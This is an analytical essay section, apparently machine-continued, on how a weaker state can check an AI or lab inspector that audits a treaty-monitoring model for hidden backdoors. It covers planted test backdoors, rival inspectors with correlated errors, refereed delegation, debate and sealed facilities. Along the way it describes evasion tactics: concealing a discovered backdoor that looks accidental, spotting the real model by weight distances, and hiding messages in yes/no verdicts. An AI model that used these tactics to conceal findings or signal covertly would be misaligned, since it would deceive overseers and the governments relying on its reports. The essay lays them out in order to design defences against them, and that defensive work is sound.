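The commissioning party can check the inspector by submitting models in which it has planted hidden functions. The weaker state's laboratory could train 20 extra monitors, each with a different hidden function, along with a few clean ones, and send them with the real monitor in random order. It would first give the inspector a hash of a list of what it had planted, so that the laboratory couldn't change the list later. The inspector would have to describe each hidden function and its trigger, because if it only had to say yes or no, it could get all 20 right by always saying yes.

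If the inspector reports all 20 functions, the weaker state can be 95 per cent confident that the reporting rate for functions of this kind is at least 86 per cent. An inspector with a rate of 86 per cent would report all 20 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the inspector leaves out one of the 20, the lower bound falls to about 78 per cent. For a lower bound of 95 per cent, the inspector would have to report 59 out of 59.

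The reporting rate is the detection rate multiplied by the share of discoveries that the inspector discloses. An inspector that reports 12 of 20 planted functions may have missed the other eight or concealed them, and the weaker state can't tell which. But the inspector takes a risk each time it conceals a function, because it doesn't know which ones the weaker state planted. If it found 21 functions, 20 of them planted, and concealed one at random, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the weaker state had planted that one and would notice the omission. A sensible inspector would instead conceal a function that looked accidental, so some of the planted functions should look like ordinary gaps in the training data and also be useful to the inspector.

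The inspector must also be unable to recognise the real monitor. If the laboratory made the other copies by briefly retraining it, each copy's weights would usually be closer to the original's than to those of the other copies, so an inspector could identify the original by comparing these distances. The laboratory would have to train every monitor from different starting weights, which is probably feasible for a system that only counts launchers. It would also have to withhold the build record until this stage was over, because the doctored images would reveal the planted functions.

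Even a perfect score doesn't show that the inspector can find functions unlike the 20 planted ones. The laboratory can plant only what its engineers know how to make, and an expert saboteur may know how to make something different. The score also doesn't show that the inspector would report functions that its own side introduced, perhaps through a part it supplied, because it could report every planted function and still leave those out.

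### Using rival inspectors

A second inspector may find what the first one missed or kept. If each misses 30 per cent of hidden functions and their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. More generally, if each misses a fraction m, the fraction that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both inspectors always miss the same functions. With m at 30 per cent and ρ at 0.2, they jointly miss about 13 per cent.

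Inspectors that use similar AI tools may have much more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.56. At that level, two inspectors that each missed 30 per cent would jointly miss about 21 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if their errors were independent. Choosing between answers is a different task from finding backdoors, so the correlation for inspectors could be higher or lower.

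It isn't clear how much choosing tools from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07.

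People who work independently can also make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985), programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but in a million tests, two or more failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A second inspector from another country may therefore be less useful if it follows the same textbook as the first than if it uses a different method, such as starting from the weights when the first starts from the monitor's behaviour.

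The weaker state can measure how much the two inspectors' errors overlap by sending both the same planted functions. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that AI judges share. If each inspector misses six of the 20 functions and their errors are independent, they should have about two misses in common. Five shared misses would mean a correlation of about 0.76, although 20 examples give only a rough estimate.

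One working trigger is enough to show that a system has hidden functionality, so the inspectors don't have to agree. Even a fairly weak second inspector is therefore worth having if it looks in different places from the first.

The two inspectors should also have different interests. If the stronger state's inspectors work alongside inspectors from its main rival, a function that one side finds and conceals may appear in the other's report. The side that concealed it could claim to have missed it, but would no longer have the function to itself. In the ministry's case, two competing laboratories would each enjoy finding what the other had missed, and the ministry could pay a bonus for such discoveries. However, this arrangement exposes the system to a second foreign organisation, and the two inspectors might still agree to keep a discovery between them.

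### Settling what a test returned

Some tests need far more computing power than the weaker state has, such as training hundreds of comparison monitors. If two inspectors run the same test and report different results, the weaker state can't repeat it to see who is right. Refereed delegation lets it settle the dispute by repeating one small step. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a version in which a client gives the same computation to several servers and is guaranteed the correct answer as long as one of them is honest.

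Suppose a test has eight steps, and each step adds the monitor's errors on another batch of images to a running total. The inspectors' records are as follows.

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A's total | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| Inspector B's total | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 |

At first, the referee knows only that the final totals differ. It asks for the totals after step 4, and both inspectors say 10. It asks about step 6 and gets 15 and 17, then about step 5 and gets 14 and 16, so the inspectors first differ at step 5. The referee itself runs the monitor on the fifth batch, finds four errors, and concludes that A is right.

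Each question halves the range, so a test with a million steps takes about 20 questions and one with a billion takes about 30. The state after each step of a real computation can be much larger than a single number. *Specular* (2022) explains that the servers therefore send a hash of the state, which also prevents them from changing their account later. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud services.

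*Verde* (2025) adapts the method to neural networks. It narrows a dispute to one step of training or use, then to a single operation within it. Rounding could give honest inspectors different answers on different chips, so *Verde* includes a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. At least two servers have to do the work, which doubles the computation, but the total overhead stays below a factor of ten.

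This method settles what a test returned, but not whether the inspectors ran the right tests. If both inspectors honestly report that the monitor passed every test, the referee has nothing to resolve, even if no test contained the backdoor's trigger. The method needs an exact list of steps, and nobody can write one for "find any backdoor". It also fails if the inspectors agree on a false answer.

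*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) comes closer to the broader question. It shows how a weak referee can use two rival experts, at least one of them honest, to decide which of two models makes fewer mistakes over all possible inputs. One expert states a total for all the inputs and for each half of them. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and the other expert points to that half. The experts divide it again, and so on, until they reach a single input that the referee can check. The procedure can require just one look at the true answer. For the treaty monitor, this might mean one visit to see whether a launcher is under a particular roof.

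However, the experts may have to examine every possible input. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this kind of work, even when the experts can read the models' code, provided that certain famous problems are as hard as mathematicians believe. Their method can be efficient when the answer depends on only a few known inputs. It might therefore suit the part of the monitor that compares counts with treaty limits, but not the part that recognises launchers.

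### Cross-examining the inspector

The weaker state is poorly placed to judge alone whether the inspectors have done enough. In debate, a proposal from AI safety research, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either. In the treaty case, one inspector could defend the clean report while the other tried to show what the inspection had left out. If the critic pointed out that nobody had tested roofs covered in snow, the weaker state could ask for that test without deciding who had argued better.

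Shulman's suggestion that a weaker party's models could cross-examine a stronger one applies to inspectors too. The weaker state's models could ask how many triggers of each kind the inspector had tried, then compare the answers with the inspector's logs. He also told 80,000 Hours that researchers could test rules of this sort by giving a strong model a reason to lie and seeing whether it could do so without breaking the rules. The laboratory could use the planted copies for this, asking its best model to defend a clean report on a monitor with a known backdoor and seeing whether the questioners noticed anything wrong.

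Experiments suggest that debate helps some judges and not others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker AI models to decide whether a stronger model had solved a programming or logic problem correctly. In one version, the stronger model defended its answer alone. In the other, a critic could agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

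The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good critique may be enough. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

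People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than weak AI models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for true and false claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the 507 people in the study began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

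An inspector explaining its own clean report is in much the same position as the single adviser, so the weaker state should be wary of relying on that explanation. It would do better to hear a critic debate the inspector, with several officials judging. Carro and colleagues got their best accuracy, 65.3 per cent, by combining people's judgements in a weighted vote, but guessing between two claims would be right half the time. The weaker state should probably use debate to decide which tests to order next, since it can check the results of those tests. Debate can't reveal a backdoor that neither the inspector nor the critic has found.

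### Inspecting without taking secrets away

A weaker state that worries about its inspector copying the weights may restrict access so much that the inspection is useless. Cryptographers have a partial solution called secure computation, which lets two parties calculate something from their private data without showing it to each other. In one version, software splits each secret number into two random-looking shares and gives one to each party's computer. Suppose the arithmetic starts again at 0 after 99. The number 37 could become 82 and 55, and the number 25 could become 14 and 11. The first computer adds its shares to get 96, and the second gets 66. These add up to 162, or 62 after dropping the hundred, so the computers have found the sum of 37 and 25 without either one seeing those numbers.

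The computers can add secret numbers easily, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two of them. A neural network multiplies millions of numbers for each image, so a long inspection would be very slow. Secure computation might be practical for a few hundred secret test images, but probably not for a search through the network's internal activity.

The alternative is a neutral facility, where the builder brings the weights, the inspector brings its tests, and both guard the building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose small computing clusters that rival states could secure together, as part of a larger system for checking how each side uses AI. They think such verification is achievable, but many of the technologies it requires don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attack. One small monitor would need far less equipment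 than the large data centres they consider.

Human inspectors would remember what they saw, but an AI auditor could do the work inside the sealed facility, give its verdict, and have its memory erased before anyone opened the doors. It could read the secret satellite images and the build record without revealing either government's material to the other. The facility could also control who received the results. If the auditor told both governments whether it had found a hidden function but described the trigger only to the weaker state, the stronger state could refuse the monitor but could not keep the trigger for itself.

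The verdict could still carry a hidden message. Ten yes-or-no answers can encode any of 1,024 messages, and a dishonest auditor could use a false alarm to tell its makers something about the weaker state's images. The governments could limit the auditor to one yes-or-no answer per inspection and require it to demonstrate any trigger inside the facility.

Deciding who supplies the auditor is harder. If the stronger state does, the weaker state must again trust its rival's AI. If the auditor is an open model that both can examine, the builder can privately test sabotaged monitors against it until one passes. Several auditors from different countries would be harder to corrupt or prepare for, although the evidence on shared errors suggests that they might miss the same things. The weaker state could first test all of them on its planted functions.

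### Neutral auditors, liability and publication

An auditor from a neutral country has less reason to mislead anyone, but may lack the necessary skill. The organisations with the most experience inspecting advanced models are mainly leading AI companies and government institutes, many of them in the stronger state or its allies. Even the British institute's inspectors did badly in the sandbagging contest.

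Suppose a neutral auditor finds 20 per cent of hidden functions and reports them all, while the stronger state finds 60 per cent. The stronger state is the more useful inspector if it reports more than a third of what it finds. But it would choose what to leave out, and might report every minor fault while concealing the one function that mattered. The weaker state could therefore use both inspectors. The neutral auditor could also do jobs that need less expertise, such as keeping the list of planted functions, running the secure facility and refereeing disputed results.

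Liability could make a hired laboratory more careful. Suppose a thorough search costs $2 million more than a superficial one and raises the detection rate from 10 to 50 per cent. If one system in ten contains a hidden function, the extra work prevents a wrong clean report in 4 per cent of cases. If one in four wrong reports is discovered, the extra work lowers the laboratory's chance of having to pay by one percentage point. The laboratory therefore saves money by being thorough only if a wrong report would cost it more than $200 million. Few laboratories would accept that risk without insurance, and one that did would be tempted to raise an alarm whenever it was unsure. The contract should therefore also penalise alarms that the laboratory can't support.

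A weaker state would struggle to collect damages from a stronger one, so it could ask the stronger state to deposit money in a third country, to be forfeited if evidence emerged that its inspectors had suppressed a finding. That evidence would probably have to come from an insider. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, although how well they work depends on how many people are involved in a deception and how loyal they are. If 30 people knew about a suppressed backdoor and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that someone would do so within five years would be about 95 per cent. With only three people, it would be about 26 per cent. An inspector planning to keep a discovery secret would tell very few people, so the weaker state should ask for large inspection teams whose members all see the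 results.

Publishing the tests and their results would let outside researchers point out what the inspector neglected, and would put the inspector's reputation behind the clean report. But it would also help the next saboteur, and if a trigger were published before the builder repaired the monitor, anyone could use that trigger. The inspector could instead publish a hash of its test plan before starting and release the plan a few years later. Outsiders could then check whether the inspector had followed the plan, and the inspector would know from the start that they would check.
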